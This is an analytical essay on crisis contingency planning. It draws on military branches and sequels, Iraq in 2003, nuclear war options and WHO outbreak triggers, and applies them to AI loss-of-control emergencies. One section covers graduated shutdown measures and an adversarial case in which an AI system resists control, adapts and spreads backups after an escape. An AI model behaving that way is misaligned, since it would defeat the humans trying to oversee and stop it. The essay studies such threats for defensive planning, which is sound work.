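A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is needed and helps without severe side effects. Another rule counts only the scenarios in which the capability has no substitute. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counts only the scenarios in which a capability can change the course of the crisis. Mobilizing institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed models. If the broader pattern holds, governments could start on coordination before they agree about which AI risks are most likely.

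The most worrying result is that a single loss-of-control scenario can depend on up to 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, so building only half of them might achieve very little.

This finding is tentative. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Twelve is also the maximum, and scenarios within a class differed from one another about as much as the classes did. Whether a capability has a substitute is partly a guess, since no government has faced such a crisis. Rating everything would mean 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario (65 × 28), each needing several experts, so Hammond's complaint about staff time applies too. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two steps that take little effort and that governments could take before any crisis. Governments could name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and check which contacts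 at AI companies and allied regulators would take part in a response.

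## Writing branches, sequels and decision points

A reserve plan is hard to start if nobody has worked out when to switch to it. Military staffs deal with this by writing alternatives into the main plan. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) defines a branch as an option within one phase of an operation that lets the commander respond to a setback or an opportunity and still reach the original objective. It defines a sequel as an option for the next phase or operation, which planners write around a likely outcome of the current one. A decision point, in the same doctrine, is an event in time or space at which planners expect the commander to have to choose.

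American doctrine uses the same vocabulary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued an edition of its main planning text, Joint Publication 5-0, in 2020. A file name in their March 2025 chart, *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, suggests that they have amended it since, but only people with a military access card can open the current text. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) is the newest edition of a primer that accompanies Joint Publication 5-0.

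### Working back to the latest moment

NATO illustrates the method with an example in which one base supplies the whole force under the main plan. The staff ask what could change during each phase. One possibility is that the enemy threatens the base with a ground attack, in which case the alternative is to move people and incoming equipment to a second base.

Next the staff list the information the commander would need to order the move. The commander needs confirmation from intelligence that the threat has degraded the first base for more than two weeks. The commander also needs to know that the second base can receive people and equipment, that the host country's troops are ready to guard it, and that the commander has the authority to order the move. Staffs can find such branches by talking through the plan or by playing it against an opponent. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine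 Corps Planning Process* lists branches and sequels among the main results of war-gaming a course of action.

The last step is to work out when the commander has to decide. NATO recommends recording the earliest and latest time for each decision, but its supply-base example leaves both out. To use invented numbers, suppose the staff expect the first base to become unusable 30 days after the threat begins, and the move takes 18 days. The commander must then give the order by day 12. But no one can confirm that the threat has lasted more than two weeks until after day 14, so a commander who waits for that confirmation will finish the move too late.

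The staff could require less confirmation, which would mean more false alarms. They could also shorten the lead time by stocking the second base in advance. If that cut the move to 10 days, the commander could wait until day 20. The earliest time can also rule out a branch. If the host country can't supply guards until day 25, the commander can't order the move with everything in place and still finish in time.

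A decision point leaves the commander a choice, whereas a trigger calls for activation. Planners can use a trigger to help inform a decision, though setting its threshold is a separate problem.

### Tying contingency plans to daily work

*Joint Planning* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017) applies the same idea to whole contingency plans, treating them as branches and sequels to campaign plans, which organize each combatant command's daily activities outside combat. According to NDU Press (2017), these campaigns pursue American objectives short of armed conflict and set conditions for a contingency, should one occur. Contingency plans should therefore include options to escalate, to de-escalate and to return to the campaign.

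The main advantage is that people doing current work have a reason to keep the reserve plan up to date. Staff who deal with an ally every week will soon hear that it has closed a port. The 2017 edition also links their regular assessments of the campaign to the assumptions behind the contingency plans. However, doctrine sets out what staffs should do and is not evidence that they do it.

When the plans are tied together, however, people who run the main plan may carry its optimism into the alternatives, so that both fail for the same reason. A team training an AI model, for example, may find it hard to imagine why anyone would stop the run, so someone outside the team should check its branches.

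Planners can easily leave out the option to return to normal work, and OpenAI seems to have had no such option ready after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Iraq in 2003

After the American bombing of Iraq in late 1998, General Anthony Zinni realized that he had a plan to defeat Saddam Hussein's army but none to rebuild the country. Zinni led US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. In doctrinal terms, the war plan had no sequel, so in June 1999 CENTCOM held a three-day seminar, Desert Crossing, to work on one. According to the Hoover Institution, more than 70 people discussed a draft plan of the same name, including officials from the State and Defense departments, the National Security Council and the CIA.

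Strother (2006) introduced the documents in *Post-Saddam Iraq* when the National Security Archive, a research institute, published them. The participants examined a "most likely" case and a "worst case". They warned that rival groups would compete for power, that Iraq might split along religious or ethnic lines and that its neighbors might interfere. Securing the borders and restoring order might not be enough if Iraqis saw the new government as weak or as a tool of foreigners. Some groups of participants expected widespread bloodshed under a transitional government as factions tried to eliminate their enemies. The report judged democracy infeasible and recommended that the United States help Middle Eastern governments set up a transitional government.

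The games assumed 400,000 troops. Even with that many, according to CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*, chaos might follow.

Zinni then asked the State Department, the Commerce Department and others to take on parts of a reconstruction plan. By his account, they refused even to look at it, so CENTCOM began the work alone. Zinni retired in 2000. When war seemed likely, he called CENTCOM and told the staff to "dust off" Desert Crossing, but they had never heard of it and said they had orders to leave the planning to the Pentagon.

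Victor Renuart, an Air Force general who directed CENTCOM's operations during the invasion, remembered it differently. He said planners had considered the study's conclusions and rejected them because they called for three armored divisions, while CENTCOM wanted one armored division and one lighter one. Neither general is a neutral witness, because Zinni had publicly opposed the war and Renuart had helped to run it. Both accounts could be true, since senior planners may have rejected a study that the people answering the telephone had never seen.

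The 2003 Iraq war plan included a post-combat phase, Phase IV. Planners expected Iraqi ministries and police to keep working and intended to use Iraqi soldiers for reconstruction. On 20 January 2003, two months before the invasion, President Bush created the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance to run the civilian side. In April, looters stripped many of the ministries in Baghdad, and many police officers left their posts. In May, the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government that replaced the office, dissolved the Iraqi army. Defenders of the decision argued that the soldiers had already gone home.

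The Americans had a sequel, but it depended on Iraqi institutions surviving the war, and it seems to have had no workable branch for their collapse. It also provided fewer people than earlier planners had wanted. Strother notes that Zinni's plan called for 240,000 more troops than Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved, which implies an approved force of about 160,000. The first version under Zinni's successor, Tommy Franks, still called for 385,000. Zinni had also proposed civilian offices in all 18 provinces, but the occupation authority set itself up only in Baghdad.

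### Was the missing plan to blame?

One reply is that leaders made bad policy choices, which no document would have prevented. Rumsfeld, for example, knew that military planners wanted a much larger force and insisted on a smaller one, and the occupation authority dissolved an army that the planners had meant to use. But Thomas Blanton, the National Security Archive's director, noted that the 1999 game suggested even the larger force might not have been enough.

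Disagreement over who should govern Iraq also supports the reply. In the war game in Brookings' *Lesson from a Future War with Iraq*, American forces reached the gates of Baghdad before the American team had agreed who should replace Saddam. Different parts of the administration backed exiles, defecting generals or a military occupation. When an Iraqi general offered to remove Saddam, the team turned him down because its members still disagreed. Planners can't write a detailed sequel to an invasion if their leaders haven't decided what kind of government should come next.

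The reply is persuasive about the largest decisions but less so about the first weeks. Almost any new government would have needed intact ministries, police and electricity, so staff could have planned to protect them without knowing who would take power. By writing the sequel, planners would also have learned when leaders had to make the remaining decisions. Finding and preparing civilian administrators for 18 provinces would probably have taken many months, so the deadline for deciding fell well before the invasion. Planners could at least have presented this deadline to the president, even if they couldn't ensure a good decision.

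### An illustration for an AI developer

The table below applies the method to an imaginary frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The events, dates and job titles are invented. Under the main plan, the company trains a model for 90 days and tests it for another 30. Staff begin using an early version on day 60, and the company releases the finished model to customers on day 120.

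| Illustration only | Branch 1: sealed training | Branch 2: limited release | Sequel: after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Tests on day 45 show that the model can break into well-defended systems | Outside testers get past the model's safeguards | The model causes serious harm after release, and the company withdraws it |
| What the company does | Finishes training on sealed computers and keeps the model from most staff | Releases the model only to customers it has vetted | Moves customers to the previous model, then repairs or retires the new one |
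| Decision point | Day 48, when the results arrive | Day 110, when the testers report | The hour of the withdrawal |
| Required information | Test results; whether sealed computers are free | How often harmful requests succeed; whether the list of vetted customers is ready | Whether the previous model has the same fault; whether it is still running |
| Decider | Head of security | Chief executive | Incident director on duty |
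| Lead time | 10 days | 7 days | 6 hours if the previous model is still running, 5 days if not |
| Latest time for the order | Day 50 | Day 113 | The same hour |

Branch 1 has the tightest schedule. Moving the training takes ten days and staff get the model on day 60, so the head of security must order the move by day 50. The test results arrive on day 48, so if the tests slip by three days, the sealed computers won't be ready in time. The company can guard against this with a written rule that staff don't get the model by default until the head of security has made a decision. A missed deadline would then delay the project rather than expose the company's network.

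The sequel requires a decision well before anything has gone wrong. Customers can return to the previous model within six hours only if the company has kept it running. By day 120 other teams will probably want the computers it runs on, and an executive has to refuse them while the release still looks like a success. Postwar Iraq posed a similar problem, because the slowest parts of the sequel had to begin while leaders were still thinking about the invasion.

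### Keeping the number of branches small

Planners can't write out every alternative, because each yes-or-no decision doubles the number of possible paths. Five decisions produce 32 paths, and ten produce 1,024. Planners therefore write out only a few branches in detail, usually for the most likely and the most dangerous events, much as Desert Crossing's participants examined two cases.

They can reduce the number further by grouping events that need the same response. A theft of the model, a break-in by the model and a failed safety test might all lead the company to move training onto sealed computers, so one branch could cover all three. How much detail they write can also depend on how long the response takes to prepare. If staff could improvise it in an hour, a line naming the person to call may be enough. A response that needs a second set of sealed computers requires a full plan and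 a budget, because nobody can buy and install them during the emergency.

Planning only for likely events and dangerous ones can still leave a gap between them, as Britain's two disease scenarios did. Planners should therefore check whether any of their branches would work for a few intermediate events. The imaginary developer might ask what it would do if the model turned out to be dangerous on day 70, when hundreds of employees were already using it. Branch 1 would not work as written, because the company would first have to cut off their access.

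## Giving leaders options they are willing to order

A plan's branches are of little use if leaders would refuse to order any of them. The first integrated American plan for nuclear war, SIOP-62 (the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962), had 14 options, and the smallest would have used 1,685 nuclear weapons.

### How SIOP-62 grew so large

In the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range nuclear forces, and the regional commanders each planned their own nuclear strikes, often against the same targets. President Eisenhower wanted a single plan. In February 1960 he approved a secret study's conclusion that the United States would "prevail" only by attacking a mix of military targets and cities. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, noted that prevailing in the study meant killing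 more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese.

A joint staff in Omaha, under Strategic Air Command's commander, Thomas Power, started with more than 80,000 potential targets. They cut the list to 3,729 installations and grouped neighboring ones, so that 1,060 aim points covered them all. The plan took effect in April 1961. The numbers come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing for President Kennedy that the political scientist Scott Sagan published in 1987. With 15 minutes' warning, the United States could launch 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons; with 14 hours or more, 2,244 carrying 3,267. The options differed only in how long the forces had to get ready, so a president could choose the size of the attack but not its purpose.

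Much of this size came from a demand for near-certainty. In February 1961 Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that lowering the required chance of severe damage from 90% to 70% would halve the forces needed, and raising it to 99% would double them. Simple probability gives about the same ratios. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), the White House adviser Carl Kaysen put the average weapon's chance of reaching its target at about 57%. If weapons succeed or fail independently and every hit does severe damage, the chance that *n* weapons all fail is 0.43ⁿ. Planners then need an average of about 1.4 weapons per target for a 70% chance of severe damage, 2.7 for 90% and 5.5 for 99%.

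The planners also counted only blast damage and ignored fire and fallout. By their standards, destroying a city like Nagasaki would take three 80-kiloton weapons, although one 22-kiloton bomb had devastated Nagasaki in 1945.

The writer Fred Kaplan found estimates that the forces on alert would kill 175 million Soviet and Chinese people and that the full force would kill 285 million. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), the Joint Chiefs (the heads of the armed services) estimated in June 1961 that the full force would kill 54% of the Soviet population and 16% of China's. They expected that even a U.S. first strike would severely damage only 42% of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces, so the Soviets could still hit back.

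China was on the target list whether or not it was at war. During the plan's review, the Marine Corps commandant, David Shoup, asked Power whether there was an option to leave China out if it wasn't fighting. By Kaplan's account, Power said he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that a plan was not a good one if it killed millions of Chinese in someone else's war. Eisenhower told an aide that the number of targets and the overkill frightened the devil out of him, but he was about to leave office and it was too late to change course.

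### Kennedy asks for something smaller

On 13 September 1961 General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". Kennedy could spare targets in Eastern Europe, apart from air defenses, and could in principle forbid aiming directly at cities. But Lemnitzer warned that holding back strikes carried grave risks. The first bombers would destroy air defenses and open a path for the next ones, so leaving out some strikes would endanger others. Weapons held back might not survive for later use. Many of the roughly 800 military aim points were near cities, so millions would die anyway and Soviet leaders might not notice any restraint. And a long list of options could cause confusion after a surprise attack, with communications failing.

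These are good reasons to keep a plan simple if enemy missiles are already on their way. They are weaker if a war starts slowly, as Kennedy had most reason to expect in 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had set a deadline for a settlement over Berlin, and American plans to keep the city open began with small ground operations and ended with SIOP-62. In a memo a week before the briefing, Kaysen, an economist, had asked whether killing half the Soviet population was an appropriate next step after Soviet troops had driven back three American divisions, and whether the President would "be ready to take it."

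Kaysen's study sketched a smaller attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. It covered 88 aim points: 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases where bombers would stop on the way, and 16 points at missile sites. Strikes on the staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 targets to hit first. Because 21 bombers could each hit two targets, 41 bombers would be enough, or 55 if a quarter failed to get through. Kaysen expected 500,000 to 1 million Soviet deaths. Most American forces would stay in reserve, to give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities.

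Kaysen called the sketch crude and asked the military to study it properly. The plan would work only if dozens of bombers crossed the Soviet border at low altitude without anyone raising the alarm, and if American intelligence had found the missile sites. Kaysen estimated that even a few megatons on American cities could kill 5 to 13 million people.

On 19 September, Lemnitzer received Kennedy's questions about whether an attack could leave out cities, China or Eastern Europe, and whether a limited first strike was feasible. William Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, recounts that Lemnitzer defended SIOP-62 as far better than anything before it and tacitly rejected the smaller strike. Kennedy therefore had no alternative to a massive attack. Khrushchev dropped the deadline in October, so nobody learned whether Kennedy would have ordered such an attack.

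### The dispute over limited options

The next plan, SIOP-63, had five main options, some of which avoided cities. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) reports that a president could combine these with various exclusions to choose among as many as 4,000 courses of action. But nearly all of them were enormous. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) shows that even the smallest of the five main options required about 3,200 weapons in 1971.

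President Nixon heard about these options a week after taking office in 1969, and they appalled him. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, feared "being paralyzed in a crisis" and pressed for smaller ones. On 17 January 1974, Nixon signed a directive, NSDM-242, ordering plans for a wide range of limited nuclear options.

Supporters argued that an enemy might attack an American ally because no one would believe a threat to kill 80 million people in response. They thought that if war came anyway, a small strike could show resolve and leave both sides a reason to stop. Kissinger expected Soviet leaders to look for excuses not to escalate. Burr describes the objections inside the government in *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*. A senior CIA official predicted an irrational response once nuclear weapons started landing. The Joint Chiefs thought the Soviets might fire their vulnerable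 missiles to avoid losing them, and that planning small strikes would weaken the threat of a large one. Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's closest advisers, signed a paper warning that the new approach came close to treating nuclear weapons as routine.

Both sides could be right, because a leader's willingness to carry out a threat makes it credible but also makes the act likelier. The dispute depends on how often small strikes would escalate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a president who has only a massive option would use it in 1% of crises and kill 200 million people, an average of 2 million deaths per crisis. With a small option, the president would strike in 5% of crises and kill 1 million people each time, but some of those strikes would escalate and kill another 200 million. The small option would save lives on average only if fewer than about one in five strikes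 escalated. If it also prevented some crises, it would be worth having even if the escalation rate were somewhat higher. Nobody knew the real rate, and an interagency study in 1973 found no guarantee that anyone could control escalation.

It was also unclear how small a limited strike should be. The National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015) describes a war game in which "limited use" meant 54 nuclear weapons. SAC's commander doubted that the Soviets would regard anything beyond a few missiles as limited. But Kissinger thought many of the proposed options were too timid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option* quotes his warning that a mild strike could persuade an enemy to persevere. An attack small enough to look limited might therefore have been too weak to end the war.

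The directive changed the main plan very little. Kissinger complained in 1975 that "The SIOP is still the same." In 1977 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a Defense Department report on the results (*Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*). The first war plan under the new guidance had taken two years to write and lowered expected Soviet deaths by only about 2%. Planners now aimed to destroy political, economic and military institutions, but most of these were where people lived. Regional commanders did write smaller options outside the main plan, mostly for military purposes. Planners had made less progress on options that would help leaders negotiate an end to a war, and the government had never held the exercises the directive called for. American plans did not include options of between 2 and 120 weapons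 until the late 1970s and early 1980s, almost two decades after Kennedy's questions.

### When planners say it can't be done

The historian David Rosenberg, whose *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) first described SIOP-62 in detail, called the plan "an American Schlieffen Plan", after Germany's plan to defeat France quickly before turning on Russia. On 1 August 1914, as the German army was mobilizing, the German ambassador in London telegraphed that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack it. Kaiser Wilhelm II told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. By his own account, Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that trying would produce a disorderly crowd without supplies. The Kaiser still ordered the army to halt at the Luxembourg border, but a small detachment had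 already crossed. Late that evening he learned that the British offer was a misunderstanding, and he let Moltke go ahead.

Hermann von Staab, a railway officer on the General Staff, took Moltke's answer as an insult to the railway staff. In *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts", 1925) he argued that, if given notice on 1 August, the railways could have taken four of Germany's seven armies east by 15 August and left three to defend the west. Staab had a professional reputation to defend, and he had years to work out a question that Moltke had to answer in minutes. But he claimed less than the Kaiser had asked for, and his claim is plausible because the General Staff had kept an eastern deployment plan up to date until 1913.

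Moltke was probably right that he could not safely turn the whole army around that night. The main reason was that his staff had stopped maintaining the alternative plan a year earlier. When planners say that something is impossible, leaders should ask, before a crisis, whether it would still be impossible with a year's preparation.

### What makes an option usable

Planners can start with the smallest action that would do some good, then add larger ones. Leaders who are unsure how serious a threat is will look at the small actions first. SIOP-63 gave a president thousands of combinations but nothing small, so the number of options in a plan is a poor guide to whether leaders will be willing to order one.

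Leaders will also order an action more readily if they can undo it. SAC's bombers could turn back for roughly the first six hours, whereas nobody could recall a missile. But Kaysen noticed that the returning bombers would need about eight hours before they could take off again. Leaders who feared an attack during that gap might refuse to accept that an alarm was false. Planners therefore have to ensure that leaders can undo an action safely.

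A plan that leaders can stop partway is harder to design, because each stage has to work without the next. In SIOP-62 the early strikes cleared the way for later ones, which made the whole attack more efficient but gave the president no good place to stop. Kaysen's plan had a stopping point after the first raid, but most of the force had to wait in reserve, where a Soviet attack might destroy it.

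### Graduated measures for AI

Gruetzemacher proposes different measures for loss of control depending on whether it is accidental or adversarial. In an accidental case, no AI system is trying to defeat the response. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money too fast for people to intervene. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that operators install beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading in a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings become unsafe. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the AI disconnected.

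In an adversarial case, an AI system resists control and adapts to what people do. Officials would take increasingly severe measures, with approval from a higher level for each step, and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher sorts both kinds of measure into three classes of severity.

| Class | Accidental: circuit-breakers | Adversarial: graduated measures |
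|---|---|---|
| 0: affects one data center at most | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting networks, denying computing power, acting with other countries |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

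Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic circuit-breakers in Class 2, because a false positive would do so much harm. Class 1 covers everything from closing one cloud region to cutting off much of a country's network, so planners should divide it into smaller steps. Otherwise, if isolating one data center isn't enough, officials could face a jump almost as large as the one from Berlin to SIOP-62.

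Officials might never use a plan whose only step was to shut down national infrastructure. The shutdown would definitely harm hospitals and food supplies, and they would have to order it to stop a danger they had not yet confirmed. Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown but concedes that officials may not get it quickly.

Suppose a shutdown would kill 1 million people and, if the threat is real, save 10 million. It saves more people than it kills, on average, only if the threat has more than a 10% chance of being real. If preparations cut the deaths from the shutdown to 100,000, the threshold falls to 1%, and officials could act on much earlier evidence. If the shutdown would stop the AI system only half the time, both thresholds double. Officials would probably want even more certainty, since the public would blame them for deaths from the shutdown but might never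 know about a catastrophe they had prevented.

Gruetzemacher proposes securing food, medical and power supplies beforehand. Food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher finds that no government has acted on their work. Planners can also look for a more targeted option than a blackout, which could harm patients before it stopped the AI because data centers have backup power. Cutting off the data centers directly would do less damage and might work sooner.

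Making a shutdown less harmful could also make officials too ready to order one, as critics of limited nuclear options feared. But if the emergency is accidental, no enemy will retaliate, and a brief, mistaken halt to some AI systems would be far easier to repair than a mistaken nuclear strike. The case for limited options is therefore stronger for AI shutdowns than it was for nuclear weapons.

Starting with small steps works less well in adversarial cases, where it could give the AI system time to spread. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a capable system still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet built up backups elsewhere. Officials who spent that period on closer monitoring could lose their best chance to stop it. They may also mistake an adversarial case for an accident and order a quick reset, which would reconnect a hostile system.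 Gruetzemacher admits that the framework does not explain how to tell the two apart. Officials therefore need authority to skip the early steps and prior agreement on what evidence would justify doing so.

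## Setting the triggers

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a long public record of setting triggers. It has tried a scale with strict numbered levels, a looser scale, and an alarm that is either on or off. It had sounded that alarm nine times by May 2026.

### Phases that counted countries

In 2009 WHO revised its six phases for pandemic influenza so that each depended on something observers could verify.

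1. No influenza virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people.
2. An animal virus has infected people.
3. The virus has caused scattered cases or small clusters, but doesn't spread well enough between people to sustain an outbreak.
4. It spreads between people and causes outbreaks in whole communities.
5. It causes such outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions.
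6. It also does so in a country in another region.

Each phase came with actions. In phase 4, the affected country would try to contain the virus where it had appeared. In phases 5 and 6, affected countries would carry out their national pandemic plans, and other countries would prepare to do the same. The phases did not depend on how ill the virus made people, which WHO meant to grade separately as mild, intermediate or severe.

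A new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in spring 2009, and WHO moved to phase 6 on 11 June. The next day its director for the Western Pacific, Shin Young-soo, explained that phase 6 showed how far the virus had spread and did not mean it had become more dangerous. Scoop's *"The world should stay on its toes," says WHO* (2009) reported that most patients had only mild illness. But governments had prepared for a severe pandemic. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management* (2017) calls the earlier guidance "overly rigid" and reports that governments struggled to adapt their responses to a moderate pandemic.

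In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It decides when to change phase by judging the spread of the virus and the disease it causes, with no fixed count of countries. The phases describe the average situation in the world, and each government is supposed to decide what to do from its own assessment of the risk. This change removed the rigidity of the old phases, but also most of their usefulness as triggers. A health minister who hears that the world is in the alert phase knows that the danger has risen, but still needs a national rule about when to act.

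### The formal alarm

The PHEIC comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country. National officials who detect an unusual outbreak answer four questions in the treaty's Annex 2:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

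If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. It must also report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new human influenza, whatever the answers.

WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a PHEIC, an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), the Director-General consults the affected country and, if they agree that the event is a PHEIC, asks an emergency committee of outside experts what to recommend to governments. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC, but the Director-General still makes the decision.

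The International Health Regulations sensibly set different thresholds for notifying the WHO of an event and for declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A simple count of "yes" answers to a set of questions is good enough for notification, since a needless one takes up a few hours of officials' time. The treaty leaves the PHEIC decision to judgment because declaring one needlessly can damage a country's tourism and exports.

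### How quickly the alarm sounded

| Outbreak | Committee's advice | PHEIC declared |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | In favor at its first meeting, August 2014 | 8 August 2014 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | Against in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019; in favor in July | 17 July 2019 |
| COVID-19 | Split on 22 and 23 January 2020; in favor a week later | 30 January 2020 |
| Mpox | Against in June 2022; nine to six against in July | 23 July 2022 |
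| Mpox, second emergency | In favor | 14 August 2024 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | In favor, two days after the declaration | 17 May 2026 |

WHO reported the West African Ebola outbreak on 23 March 2014 and declared an emergency 138 days later, after more than 900 deaths. Internal emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 showed officials worrying that a declaration would anger the affected countries, hurt their economies or disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. More than 11,000 people eventually died. An earlier declaration would probably have saved some of them, but it's hard to guess how many because large-scale foreign help took weeks to arrive even after the declaration.

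The committee on eastern Congo turned down a declaration three times. By the third, infected travelers had crossed into Uganda. The acting chair said a declaration would achieve little and might do a lot of harm, since neighboring countries could respond by closing their borders. That may have been true, but the committee's job under the regulations was to judge whether the event was an emergency, and it was partly judging whether calling it one would be useful. It changed its advice after a case reached Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

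When the committee on the new coronavirus split in January 2020, the world had fewer than 600 confirmed cases. A week later it had about 8,000. Much of that increase came from catching up on testing, but it shows that a committee can learn little from case counts at the start of an outbreak. In 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared mpox an emergency against the advice of the committee's majority.

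### Did governments wait for the word "pandemic"?

On 11 March 2020 Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The word had no legal force under the regulations, and the formal alarm, the PHEIC, had already been in effect for 41 days. A popular account holds that governments ignored the PHEIC and began to respond when they heard the word "pandemic". The independent panel that later reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month.

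The dates only partly fit the idea that governments acted because WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic. Italy locked down the whole country on 9 March, two days before Tedros used the word, and Britain waited until 23 March. The United States barred most foreign travelers from China on 31 January, the day after the PHEIC, although WHO had advised against such restrictions. In the week of 11 March, television also showed overflowing hospitals in northern Italy, which gave European governments a more vivid reason to act than WHO's choice of word.

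Countries with few cases are better evidence for the claim. On 15 March, Kenya closed its schools with three confirmed cases, and South Africa declared a national disaster with 61. Local deaths can't explain either decision. The two governments may have been responding to the word "pandemic", to the outbreak in Italy, or to each other, and the dates alone aren't enough to separate these influences. As Völkerrechtsblog notes, governments routinely cited the PHEIC in emergency decrees, and courts considered it when they reviewed those measures. The declaration seems to have helped governments justify action more than it prompted them to act.

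### The new top level

In 2024 WHO's member states amended the regulations to add a "pandemic emergency", and the amendments took effect in September 2025. In the text reproduced by the Council of the European Union, a pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease. The disease must have spread widely to and within several countries, be overwhelming health systems, and be causing substantial social or economic disruption, though a high risk is enough for each of these conditions. It must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

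The words "high risk" allow the WHO Director-General to declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill up. But every condition has to be met, and the committee that could not agree on a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) in January 2020 would probably not have agreed on a pandemic emergency.

WHO first applied the new rules in May 2026, when laboratories confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, which is related to Ebola virus and has no approved vaccine or treatment. Two days later, Tedros declared a PHEIC but found that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. This was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with both decisions.

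WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons for acting when the Democratic Republic of the Congo had only eight confirmed cases. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many more cases were going undetected. There were already 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and two infected travelers with no apparent link had turned up in Uganda's capital within a day of each other. Under a rule that required 100 confirmed cases, none of this evidence would have counted.

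The fast alarm did not stop the epidemic in Congo. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counts 11,613 confirmed cases there by 17 November, including 5,678 deaths. A week later, Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported more than 12,000 cases and an emergency still in force. Uganda got the same alarm on the same day, but WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July. Uganda's outbreak began with two imported infections. Congo had fighting in the affected province, and the virus had spread there for some time before anyone noticed, so much of the useful warning time was gone when laboratories confirmed the outbreak.

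### Grades, numbers and obligations

Designers of a trigger have to decide whether it should have more than one level. The January 2020 committee found the yes-or-no choice too restrictive and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The 2024 amendments added a level called a pandemic emergency, but put it above the PHEIC, where it would not have helped that committee. The new level may also weaken the PHEIC if governments come to see a PHEIC as the mild option and wait for a pandemic emergency before acting.

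Fixed numerical thresholds are quick to apply and hard for a nervous official to argue with. They work badly if they are based on the wrong measure, as the 2009 phases were, or if the count depends on laboratories that are not yet running. Experts can use scraps of evidence such as the eight positive samples, but they can also be influenced by concerns about trade and pilgrimages. One compromise is to require the committee to meet within a day of a count passing a threshold, decide whether to act, and publish its reasons either way.

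The last choice is whether the trigger obliges anyone to act. WHO's recommendations after a PHEIC aren't binding. In May 2026 it advised every country to keep its borders open, and within days the United States banned entry to travelers from three African countries and Canada suspended immigration documents for their residents. Under the regulations, governments that go further than WHO recommends should have a scientific justification and report the measure within 48 hours. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) also asks all countries to report every quarter on what they have done. These duties add paperwork without supplying nurses or protective clothing. The bans also do lasting damage, because a country that expects them has a reason to hide its next outbreak.

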